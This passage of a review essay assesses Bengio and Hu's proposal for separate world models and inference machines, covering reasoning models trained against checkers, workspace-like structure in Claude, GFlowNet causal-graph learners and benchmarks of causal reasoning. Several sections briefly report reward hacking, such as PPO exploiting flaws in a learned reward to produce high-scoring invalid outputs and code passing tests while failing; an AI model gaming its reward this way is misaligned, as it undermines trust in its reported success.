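Bengio's example is therefore out of date, but his broader point about long chains of steps holds up better. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² one-digit products, which is 9 for three digits and 225 for fifteen. If a model got each product right 99% of the time and errors were independent, it would get all the products right in 91% of three-digit problems and 10% of fifteen-digit ones, before counting any mistakes in adding them up. Carrying makes the problems harder still. In *Close enough?* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-2B became less accurate at nearly every problem size as the number of carries rose.

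These errors are weak evidence that the model doesn't know the rules of arithmetic. The rules of multiplication are short, like those of Go, and a system can know them but still make mistakes when applying them. A separate world model would mainly help by catching wrong answers, since a few lines of code can check a fifteen-digit product exactly.

Models have also made large gains in mathematics that requires long proofs. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

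### Reasoning models trained against checkers

Developers now train reasoning models with a method that resembles Bengio's theorem example. They give the model a problem, let it write many attempts, and reward the attempts that pass an automatic check. For code, the check is often a set of unit tests, which compare the program's outputs on chosen inputs with the correct ones. For mathematics, developers may compare the model's answer with a known one or run a proof checker. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, is especially close to Bengio's example because it was trained on proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows.

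The checker works as a narrow world model. It holds reliable knowledge about a small domain outside the network, and it can score as many attempts as the developer can afford. But the resemblance to the 2023 proposal is only partial:

| | Bengio and Hu's proposal | Reasoning model trained against a checker |
|---|---|---|
| What scores a solution | A world model learned from data | A program written by people, or a known answer |
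| Which questions it covers | Any that the world model covers | Those with an automatic check |
| Aim of training | Produce solutions in proportion to their probability | Produce solutions that pass |
| Where general knowledge is stored | Mainly in the world model | In the same network that answers |

The largest gap is the learned world model. People can write a checker for Lean because they already know the rules of logic, but nobody can write one that reliably predicts whether a new drug will harm patients. A system would have to learn the relevant world model from data, and might get it wrong. The inference machine could then earn high rewards for solutions that exploit those mistakes. Unit tests already have a mild form of this problem, because code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

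Calibrated uncertainty is also missing. Under a pass-or-fail reward, an answer with a 30% chance of passing scores 0.3 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0, so the reward favors guessing. Developers could instead score stated probabilities, for example by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). If the correct probability of rain given a wet road is 0.69, a model that stated 0.69 would lose 0.21 on average, and one that was certain of rain would lose 0.31. This scoring would favor calibrated answers, but someone would still have to find out whether it had rained.

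Reasoning models therefore support the proposal's claim about inference, that a large network can improve a great deal by practising against a compact and reliable source of knowledge. They provide little evidence that a learned, uncertain world model could replace the checker.

### Workspace-like structure in Claude

Bengio and Hu also wrote that language models do not think as humans do. Citing global workspace theory, they argued that the limited capacity of the brain's workspace forces human world models to be compact and modular. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude models have a structure with several of the same functions as the brain's workspace.

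They looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they estimated how a small change to the activations at a given layer affects the model's tendency to output that token, immediately or later. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gave one direction in the activations for each token. Typically, only about 25 of these directions are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

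Activation edits showed that this small part matters for reasoning. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Swaps like this produced the intended answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 question types, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength.

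More routine processing did not depend on these directions in the same way. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model identify the passage as French and name Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Suppressing the most active directions across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but had almost no effect on tasks such as classifying sentiment. Accuracy on maths word problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold every intermediate result in its activations.

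Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research and emphasise that nobody designed or trained the network to have this structure. They also note differences from the brain. Loops between brain regions keep the human workspace active, while a transformer passes information forward through its layers and can loop only by producing more text. The 25 active directions also exceed the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, though many overlap in meaning, and later analysis suggested about six distinct ideas. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has the full architecture the theory ascribes to the brain.

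The finding weakens the post's contrast between language models and human thought, but it matters less to the case for a separate world model. The same network still stores and uses the fact that spiders have eight legs, and the experiments do not show whether Claude's knowledge is compact or causal. However, they show that different computations can reuse one representation, which is part of what Bengio and Hu wanted from modularity. It is also less clear that designers need to build in a bottleneck, since ordinary training seems to have produced something like one.

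## Systems built on the proposal, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, researchers have built working versions of several parts of Bengio and Hu's proposal, often with Bengio as a co-author. Some systems infer causal models from data, and others use a network trained to sample explanations or reasoning steps. None of them has learned a general world model. The causal models cover at most 61 variables, and the other systems handle narrow tasks such as parsing short sentences, solving competition mathematics problems, writing code and solving puzzles.

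### Posteriors over causal graphs

Most programs that learn a causal graph from data return a single graph, which can make predictions overconfident when data are scarce. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, trained a GFlowNet to draw graphs from the posterior instead. Their system, DAG-GFlowNet, builds each graph as follows:

1. Start with all the variables and no arrows.
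2. Rule out every arrow that is already present or would close a loop. The program keeps a table of which variables lead to which and updates it after each addition, so it never has to search the graph for loops.
3. Let the network choose at random between stopping and adding one of the allowed arrows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network stops.

The reward for a graph G is its prior probability times the probability of the data D under it, R(G) = P(G) P(D | G). Every graph along the way is a possible answer, so the flow through G times the probability of stopping there must equal R(G). Substituting R(G)/P(stop | G) for the flow in the detailed-balance condition gives, for a graph G′ with one more arrow than G,

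R(G′) P_B(G | G′) P_F(stop | G) = R(G) P_F(G′ | G) P_F(stop | G′)

The network therefore has to learn only the probabilities of its actions, not the flows. The calculation also takes little compute, because adding an arrow into a variable changes only how well the graph predicts that variable.

Suppose the levels of two proteins, X and Y, tend to rise and fall together. Observation alone cannot distinguish X → Y from Y → X, just as the rain table could not show whether rain wets roads or wet roads cause rain. To use invented numbers, the posterior might be 0.45 for each arrow and 0.10 for no link. A perfect GFlowNet then stops at the empty graph with probability 0.10 and adds each arrow with probability 0.45. After adding one arrow it has to stop, because the reverse arrow would close a loop. The condition holds for X → Y, since 0.45 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 × 0.45 × 1. A program that returned only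 one graph would have to choose between the arrows arbitrarily and would have a 55% chance of being wrong.

Now a biologist blocks X with a drug and measures Y. The results are nine times as likely under X → Y as under either of the other graphs.

| Graph | Before the intervention | Relative likelihood of the new data | Product | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0.45 | 9 | 4.05 | 0.88 |
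| Y → X | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| No link | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Dividing each product by their total, 4.60, gives the last column. Y → X is still 4.5 times as probable as no link, because forcing X doesn't affect Y in either case. The biologist would have to intervene on Y to tell those two apart.

#### Tests on simulated and real data

Deleu and colleagues first tested DAG-GFlowNet with five variables, few enough for a computer to score all 29,281 possible graphs. Across 20 simulated problems with 100 observations each, its probabilities for individual arrows correlated strongly with the exact ones. With 20 variables, it was competitive with MCMC, variational methods and bootstrapping, which runs a single-graph method on many resampled versions of the data. With 50 variables, it remained competitive, but its results varied more, partly because the network underfitted.

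The results on real data were much weaker. Deleu and colleagues took 853 measurements of 11 proteins in T-cells, a kind of immune cell, and compared the inferred graphs with a published one that has 17 arrows. They measured how often a method gives a higher probability to an arrow from the published graph than to one absent from it. Guessing would score 0.5. DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.541, and six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. Turning one of DAG-GFlowNet's graphs into the published one would take 22.9 changes on average. An empty graph would need only 17, fewer than the average for any of the methods. The published graph may be incomplete, so these scores are only a rough guide.

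A second dataset had 5,400 measurements from nine experimental conditions, six of them interventions. DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.700 on it, up from 0.541 on the first dataset, and MCMC scored 0.665. Adding interventions would be expected to improve the score, but the second dataset was also larger and prepared differently. An exact calculation of the arrow probabilities scored 0.816, so the approximate methods missed a good part of the information in the data.

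More data can also make training harder. With many observations, a single arrow may change the reward enormously, and such jumps are hard for the network to fit. This is a weakness in a method for learning world models, because more data should make the right graph easier to find.

### Inferring the parameters as well

DAG-GFlowNet needs the probability of the data under a graph, averaged over every possible strength of its causal links. There are efficient formulas for this average only in limited cases, such as linear relationships with Gaussian noise. Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, avoided the average by having the GFlowNet draw the graph first and then its parameters, θ. For the wet road, it might draw the arrow from rain to road and then the probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The reward becomes

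R(G, θ) = P(D | θ, G) P(θ | G) P(G)

The new system can now model each causal link with a small neural network, so relationships need not be linear. On five-variable problems, its probabilities for the causal links had a root-mean-square error of 0.018, against 0.215 for the next best method. With 20 variables, it predicted new observations better than every other method when the relationships were linear, and about as well as the others when they were not.

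The largest test used 2,628 measurements of 61 genes. The system's prediction error on new data, measured as negative log-likelihood, was about a quarter that of the better of two MCMC methods. On the 11 proteins, its error was about 4% higher than the better MCMC method's. When it was given all 4,200 protein measurements, it also underestimated the posterior probabilities of the models it sampled. Its estimates were much closer when it was given a random sample of 100 measurements.

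These two systems come closest to learning a world model in Bengio's sense, because they produce causal models and represent uncertainty about them. But a person chose the variables in advance, and the data include measurements of all of them. A system that learns from text or images also has to identify the variables.

Both systems also need retraining when new data arrive, because the reward depends on the data. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) describes networks that take the dataset itself as input, much as a language model takes examples in a prompt. For instance, a network could train on thousands of simulated roads, each with its own chance of being wet on a given day. If all chances from 0 to 1 were equally likely beforehand, the correct estimate of a road's chance after 3 wet days out of 10 is 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.13. After 30 out of 100,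 it is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The trained network would approximate both answers without further training.

*In-Context Parametric Inference* (2025) compares networks that output a whole distribution with ones that output a single best estimate. Its tasks include estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution, the centres of several clusters, and the parameters of small regression and classification models. In these tasks, a person has already chosen the form of the model, and the network estimates its parameters.

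### A world model and an inference machine that train each other

In the graph experiments, the rule for scoring a graph stayed fixed. A month before Bengio and Hu's post, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models*, had tried a system in which the world model learns too. It is a version of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with latent variables. The world model gives the probability of each latent explanation z and of the data x given that explanation. Training alternates between two steps:

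- In the E-step, the GFlowNet learns to propose explanations for the data, with the world model's p(z) p(x | z) as the reward.
- In the M-step, the GFlowNet proposes an explanation for a real example, and the training program adjusts the world model to make the example and its explanation more probable.

In the wet road example, suppose the world model correctly has P(wet | rain) = 0.9 and P(wet | no rain) = 0.1, but starts with P(rain) = 0.5 instead of the correct 0.2. Inference then gives a 0.9 chance of rain on wet days and 0.1 on dry ones. Since 26% of days are wet, the average chance of rain is 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.31, which becomes the new P(rain). The next two rounds give 0.24 and 0.22, and further rounds approach 0.2.

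This works only because the other two numbers are fixed. If all three could change, the records would fit equally well with a world where it rains on 26% of days and the road is wet on exactly those days. Training the two parts together can therefore produce a world model that predicts well but is wrong about the causes.

Errors in one network can also mislead the training of the other, so in some experiments Hu and colleagues updated the world model only when the GFlowNet's recent loss was below a threshold. They also used the sleep phase of the wake-sleep algorithm, which trains the GFlowNet on examples that the world model generates. This helps prevent the GFlowNet from producing only a few of the possible explanations.

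On a toy problem with overlapping clusters of points, training that treated the latent variables as independent failed to find the centres of the clusters. GFlowNet-EM, which drops the independence assumption, found them about as well as exact EM.

The main experiment was learning a grammar from English sentences of up to 20 words. The latent variable was the parse tree, which shows how words group into phrases. Exact inference is possible for a context-free grammar, where each rule applies regardless of its surroundings, and it gave a prediction error of 5.61 per word on new sentences, against 5.70 for GFlowNet-EM and 5.88 for MCMC. GFlowNet-EM's advantage came with a richer grammar, in which a rule's probability could also depend on the phrase above it. Exact inference was too slow for this grammar, but GFlowNet-EM reached an error of at most 5.46. As expected from the proposal, better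 inference made a better world model practical, though only for short sentences and a world model limited to grammar.

### Hidden reasoning in language models

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, used GFlowNet training to give a language model the kind of "inner voice" that Bengio and Hu had suggested. In one of their examples, a story begins with "The cat was hungry" and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry. The model has to supply a missing middle, such as "She ate a mouse." If X is the beginning, Z the middle and Y the end, Bayes' rule gives

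p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y)

where the sum runs over every possible middle Z′. A language model can easily score one complete text, but it cannot score them all. Hu and colleagues therefore kept the original model fixed as the world model and trained a copy as the inference machine, with p(XZY) as the reward. For questions, X is the question, Z the reasoning and Y the answer. The answer is available in training, but the copy learns to generate Z from X alone, so it can also reason about new questions.

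One test showed how GFlowNet training differs from reward maximisation. When asked for random whole numbers up to 100, the original model gave some much more often than others. PPO, the reinforcement learning method used in the molecule experiments, taught it to give valid numbers but did not correct the imbalance, because all valid numbers received the same reward. After GFlowNet training, the model gave all the numbers almost equally often.

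The reasoning tests used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. One task was to classify film reviews as factual or opinionated. The other was to add and subtract several numbers, with a calculator that handled only two at a time. For the arithmetic, Hu and colleagues provided 50 worked solutions and 1,000 questions with answers but no working. All the training problems had three or four numbers. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

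| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 10 labelled examples | 64.3 | not tested | 71.4 |
| Reviews, 20 labelled examples | 69.1 | not tested | 81.1 |
| Reviews, 50 labelled examples | 89.7 | not tested | 87.7 |
| Arithmetic, 3 numbers | 72.1 | 30.6 | 95.2 |
| Arithmetic, 4 numbers | 19.6 | 13.7 | 75.4 |
| Arithmetic, 5 numbers | 12.8 | 5.6 | 40.7 |

The gains were large when training examples were scarce, but with 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning did as well on the reviews. In a third task, the model learned from 900 five-sentence stories to fill in a missing fourth sentence. GPT-4 rated the model's sentences 3.4 on average, compared with 2.7 for sentences produced after supervised fine-tuning.

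PPO did badly at arithmetic because it exploited errors in the world model, finding strings that the original model scored highly but that were not valid calculator inputs. The GFlowNet had the same flawed reward, but it was not trained to produce only the highest-scoring outputs.

Hu and colleagues point out that their method improves a language model's inference but not its knowledge, so it does not address hallucination or poor calibration. Their world model is still an ordinary language model and lacks the compact causal structure that Bengio and Hu wanted.

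### Reward matching in reasoning models

By 2025, researchers were applying GFlowNet losses to larger reasoning models. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and another 7-billion-parameter model on code. Bengio was not involved, but they drew on a paper he had co-written earlier that year about training language models with trajectory balance. Their target probability for a solution y to a problem x is

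π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(β r)

Here π_ref is the original model, r is the solution's reward relative to other attempts at the same problem, and β is 15. If four of eight attempts pass the check, the target makes a passing solution over a trillion times as probable as a failing one that had the same probability under the original model. A perfectly trained model would therefore almost always give solutions that pass, while keeping some variety among them. This differs from the calibrated uncertainty that Bengio and Hu wanted, where each answer's probability would match how likely it is to be true.

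The solutions could be up to 8,000 tokens long, which made the trajectory-balance loss unstable. To fix this, Zhu and colleagues divided each solution's log-probability by its length. But this changes the target. Setting the new loss to zero gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × (exp(β r) / Z)^|y|

where |y| is the length of the solution. The reward now has a stronger effect on long solutions than on short ones, so even perfect training would not produce the original target.

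FlowRL nevertheless had the best average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it averaged 48.4%, against 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at each problem. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%. Other methods did better on some individual benchmarks. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, FlowRL scored 54.5% with the smaller model, while REINFORCE++, a simpler method, scored 66.7%. PPO also beat FlowRL on AIME 2024 with the larger model, by 26.9% to 24.0%.

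FlowRL also led on all three coding benchmarks. A language model rated its solutions to two sets of mathematics problems as nearly twice as varied as PPO's. These results suggest that matching rewards is useful in practice, but the experiments did not involve a learned world model. The reward came from checking final answers, as in other training of reasoning models.

### Random paths in a small recursive network

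Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, a paper that Bengio co-wrote, tried a different kind of network. Their Generative Recursive Reasoning Model, or GRAM, has about 10 million parameters. It applies the same layers repeatedly to a hidden state, improving its answer without writing out any reasoning. Earlier networks of this kind, such as TRM, always follow the same path on a given puzzle. GRAM adds a random number to each component of part of its state after every update:

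h = u + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(u) and variance σ²(u)

Here u is the updated state before the noise, and the network learns the functions μ and σ². The mean μ steers the path, and the variance σ² controls how widely GRAM explores. GRAM is trained much like a variational autoencoder, not a GFlowNet. During training, a second noise generator has access to the correct answer, and a KL term brings the two generators' distributions closer together. On new puzzles, GRAM uses only the generator without access to the answer.

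GRAM solved 86.6% of hard sudoku puzzles in one attempt, compared with 83.6% for TRM. With 20 attempts and a majority vote, GRAM solved 96.1%. Given about the same amount of computation in one long run, TRM solved 92.1% and took 15 times as long, because its steps could not run in parallel. GRAM scored 50.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 9.5% on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of visual puzzles, compared with 44.6% and 7.8% for TRM.

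Puzzles with several solutions are a better test of whether a network can represent alternatives. In N-Queens puzzles, the solver must place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. With 20 attempts per puzzle, GRAM found 89.7% of the valid solutions on an 8 × 8 board and 57.5% on a 10 × 10 board. Recursive networks without randomness found at most 26.7% and 6.2%. But a conventional transformer of similar size that generated answers one token at a time found 84.8% and 53.2%, so most of the gain comes from sampling rather than recursion. Baek and colleagues measured how many solutions GRAM found, which does not show whether it produces each one with the right probability.

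GRAM would be difficult to scale up because its repeated updates have to run in sequence during training. It also lacks a separate world model. It learned from puzzles paired with their solutions, so the same parameters hold both its knowledge of the rules of sudoku and its ability to apply them, as in a language model.

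## Cause and effect in language models, 2023 to 2026

Bengio and Hu wanted world models to be causal, because the effects of an action can't be predicted from correlations alone. Language models often answer questions about cause and effect correctly. But text is full of statements like "smoking causes cancer", so a correct answer may come from reasoning or from repetition. Since 2023, researchers have tried to determine which, often by asking about invented variables or leaving out information needed to reason to the answer.

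### Pearl's three kinds of question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal models, sorts causal questions into three kinds. For the wet road, they might be:

- Association: the road is wet. How likely is it that it rained? (0.69)
- Intervention: someone hoses the road. How likely is it that it rained? (0.2)
- Counterfactual: it rained and the road was wet. Would it have been wet without the rain?

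The table of rain and wet roads is enough to answer the first question. The second also requires knowing the direction of causation. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Parrots* that counterfactual questions further require the structural equations, which compute each variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors. *CausalT5k* (2026), a set of causal test questions, divides the counterfactual calculation into three steps: inferring the background factors from what happened, changing the fact in question, and working out the consequences.

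Suppose a hose wets the road on one day in ten, whatever the weather, and rain alone wets it eight times out of nine. This gives the usual P(wet | rain) = 0.9 and P(wet | no rain) = 0.1. On a wet, rainy day, the probability that the hose was also running is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so this is the probability that the road would have been wet without the rain.

Now suppose there is no hose, but an electrical fault occurs on one day in ten. The fault closes a cover over the road if it rains and turns on a sprinkler if it doesn't. Both probabilities stay the same. But if it rained and the road got wet, there was no fault that day, so without the rain the road would have been dry. The counterfactual probability is therefore 0 instead of 0.11. No experiment on rain and road alone could tell the two mechanisms apart. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a model without a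 calibrated posterior over the background factors only generates ordinary predictions in causal language.

### Answering from the names of variables

The simplest causal test is to say which of two variables causes the other. The Tübingen cause-effect pairs are 108 such questions, such as whether altitude affects temperature or the reverse. Guessing would get about half right. Statistical methods use measurements of both variables, but a language model can answer from the names alone. Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models did this with high accuracy, and suggested using them as a source of prior causal knowledge.

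Language models did well in other early tests. In *An Explainable AI Approach to Large Language Model Assisted Causal Model Auditing* (2023), GPT-4 gave the correct causal direction in 103 of 110 cases. *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo draw causal graphs from the variables' names. Questionnaire respondents judged these graphs slightly more accurate than experts' graphs and far more accurate than those that algorithms had learned from data. This kind of knowledge could supply the prior for programs that infer a posterior over causal graphs.

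However, the models seem to have relied almost entirely on the names. *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on nine datasets, removing either the data or the cues to real-world knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.69 with both and 0.70 without the data. Without the cues it fell to 0.24, about the same as random guessing (0.25).

Zečević and colleagues also question the Tübingen pairs, whose creators do not guarantee that all the answers are correct. For one pair, the task is to decide whether the week of measurement causes the protein content of cows' milk or the reverse. The criticism is fair, but it does not explain high scores, because wrong answers in the key would lower the score of a model with accurate knowledge, unless the model had memorised the key.

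Models were worse at recognising that one event did *not* cause another. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023) tested whether models could tell if two events in a text were causally related. Across three datasets, GPT-4 recognised 92% to 97% of the causal pairs but only 34% to 41% of the non-causal pairs. The paper suggests this is because people write about causes much more often than they write that something had no effect.

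Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (*Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, 2023) believed that models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like a panel of experts, but could not yet discover new causal knowledge satisfactorily.

### The causal-parrots argument

The causal hierarchy theorem states, roughly, that observations cannot settle questions about interventions without causal assumptions. Zečević and colleagues argue that text offers a way around this limit, because it contains causal assumptions that people have written down.

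Their example is a real correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per person. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Half of the rich countries eat a lot of chocolate and, independently, half win many Nobel prizes. Poor countries do neither. A quarter of all countries win many prizes, but half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate do. If governments made people in every country eat a lot of chocolate, the share of countries winning many prizes would still be a quarter. A learner cannot know this from the national statistics alone, but if it has read that "wealth explains both", it can answer correctly without working out any causes from data.

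Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models get causal questions right only when the fact was in the training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They concede that tracing the facts through the training data may be infeasible, so their experiments test only whether models give the right answers.

The early models did badly. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 scored 100%, but an earlier version of the paper was public by then, so the questions may have been in its training data. The models were also poor at recalling known causal graphs, so Zečević and colleagues call them "weak" parrots. GPT-4's graph needed 7.4 changes on average to match a published graph about cancer, and GPT-3's needed 7.0.

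One result in the paper fits the conjecture less well. Six questions were about causal links between invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, so no text could have stated causal facts about them. GPT-4 answered all six correctly without worked examples. It could have learned the general rule about chains of causes from text, but applying a rule to new cases is a form of inference. The conjecture is more plausible for facts about the world, such as whether eating chocolate helps people win prizes, than for deductions from facts in the prompt.

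### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Pearl has argued that a system trained only to fit observed data can answer only questions of association, whatever its training objective. An earlier section described the similar claim that language models learn only by observing. But text also contains reports of experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the results of an experiment are still experimental data for someone who only reads about them.

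They tested this in artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next:

1. An expert program set each variable by force and recorded what happened to the others.
2. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention.
3. A network trained only to imitate these records. None of them came from a world in which D affected E.
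4. The network then acted for itself in new worlds where D had the strongest influence on E.

The network earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched two rules of thumb or two strategies based on correlation. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode, it learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

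Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, the reward depended on an object's colour, shape or texture. Chinchilla chose experiments to test which property mattered, then picked an object. The prompt's four worked examples covered only two of the three properties. Chinchilla could still succeed when the third property determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

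Explanations can also add information that the observations lack. In another experiment, every rewarded object differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards could not show which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape.

These experiments show that a system can learn how to find causes without running any experiments during training, but not that it can predict the effects of an intervention nobody has tried or described. The network still had to experiment in each new world, and in follow-up tests observation alone was not enough. A language model that answers a question about a new drug usually cannot run a trial first. The records also came from an expert that already knew how to experiment, in small worlds without feedback loops.

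### Corr2Cause: from correlations to causes

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark designed so that models could not solve it by recall. The model must decide whether a causal claim follows from a description of the correlations among two to six variables named by letters. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the description, assuming no hidden variables.

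Suppose A and B each correlate with C, but A is independent of B. Only one graph fits, A → C ← B, so "A directly causes C" is valid. For example, A could be rain, B a hose and C a wet road. If instead all three correlate but A is independent of B once C is known, three graphs fit: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. In two of them A does not cause C, so the same claim is invalid.

About 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a model could score 85% accuracy by always answering "invalid". Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct with the share of valid claims that it finds. Random guessing scored up to 20.4 out of 100, and always answering "valid" gives 26.4. GPT-4 scored only 29.1, and the best of 17 models, a version of BART trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored only 33.4.

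Training on more than 200,000 examples raised the best model's score to 94.7. But when Jin and colleagues reversed the alphabet in the test questions, so that A became Z and B became Y, the score fell to 67.9. When they reworded the claims instead, it fell to 55.5. A general method for inferring causes would not depend on letters or wording, so the model had learned a good deal about the phrasing of the training questions.

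Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, instead supplied a method in the prompt, the PC algorithm. It links every pair of variables, removes the links that the independences rule out, and then adds arrowheads where only one direction fits. Asking for one step at a time improved the results of five language models, and the gains held when the variables were renamed and the problems reworded. So the models originally failed partly because they did not find a suitable procedure themselves.

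Reasoning models can write out intermediate steps without such a prompt. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on Corr2Cause and found that they did better than conventional models. But *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) concluded that existing models overwhelmingly struggled with the task.

### CLadder: calculating with causes

CLadder, which another group led by Zhijing Jin released in 2023, tests all three of Pearl's kinds of question. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program creates a causal graph of yes/no variables, computes the answer to a question about it, and turns both into ordinary language. The answer is always yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. Early models scored slightly above that, and the group concluded that language models might still be far from reliable causal reasoning.

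In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the same program. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% and GPT-4 scored 71.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.4% when it answered immediately and 93.5% when it could reason first. Clarke and colleagues doubt that the improvement reflects causal reasoning, because CLadder's questions contain many shortcuts.

Many CLadder questions about the effect of a treatment begin by giving the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then the probability with it. Comparing these two numbers is nearly always enough to answer, even in questions that give seven probabilities. A random forest, a standard classifier made of many small decision trees, scored 86.8% after training on features such as the length of the question, the presence of certain words and a few of the numbers. Many CLadder questions are also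 online, so newer models may have learned the same patterns in training.

Clarke and colleagues then removed information that formal causal reasoning needs. When they deleted the background conditions and the description of the graph, five frontier models' accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities essential to the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. These results are strong evidence that models can answer many of the questions without the full calculation, but weaker evidence that they saw CLadder in training, because a model could often guess a missing graph from everyday variable names, and Clarke and colleagues found that knowing the story is often enough to predict the answer.

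Their results for separate types of question also count against a purely shortcut-based explanation. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-4 | GPT-5.5, with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 62.5 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 67.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
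| All ten types | 86.8 | 71.0 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

A collider is a common effect, such as a wet road that either rain or a hose could have caused. On days when the road is wet, rain and hosing are negatively correlated, but neither affects the other. In CLadder, the answer to a collider question depends only on whether the question says "affects" or "does not affect". This is the easiest shortcut in the benchmark, yet GPT-5.6 Sol gets three in ten of these questions wrong. On deterministic counterfactuals, the reasoning models score above 93%, while the random forest does no better than chance. Newer models may have learned subtler patterns that the forest missed, but they do not seem to rely on the ones it found.

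Recalling real-world causes does not explain the scores either. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on CLadder questions with nonsense words and 95.2% on those whose causal links contradict common sense.

Small changes in a question's wording can still make a model answer incorrectly. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it wrong almost every time. It answered a nearly identical question correctly in only 8% of attempts. Both questions required an overall probability, like the 0.26 for a wet road. On this type of question, reasoning before answering raises GPT-5.2's accuracy from 74.9% to 99.1%, so the problem probably affects immediate answers most. A system that extracted the probabilities into a separate causal model could still misread the question, but the wording would not affect its calculation.

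### Human causal errors

People also make mistakes with colliders. In the earlier example with rain and a hose, the probability of rain on a wet day was 0.53, and it should fall back to 0.1 if the hose was running. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) describes two common human errors. People lower their estimate too little, which psychologists call weak explaining away. They also tend to treat unrelated causes as related, for example by thinking, before they know anything about the road, that a hose is more likely to be running because it rained.

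Most language models do not make these errors. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that explaining away was typically much stronger in models than in people, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning strengthened it further in many models. Most models also treated the two causes as independent, although a minority linked them as people do. If models only imitated the average person's causal judgements, they should have made both errors more often.

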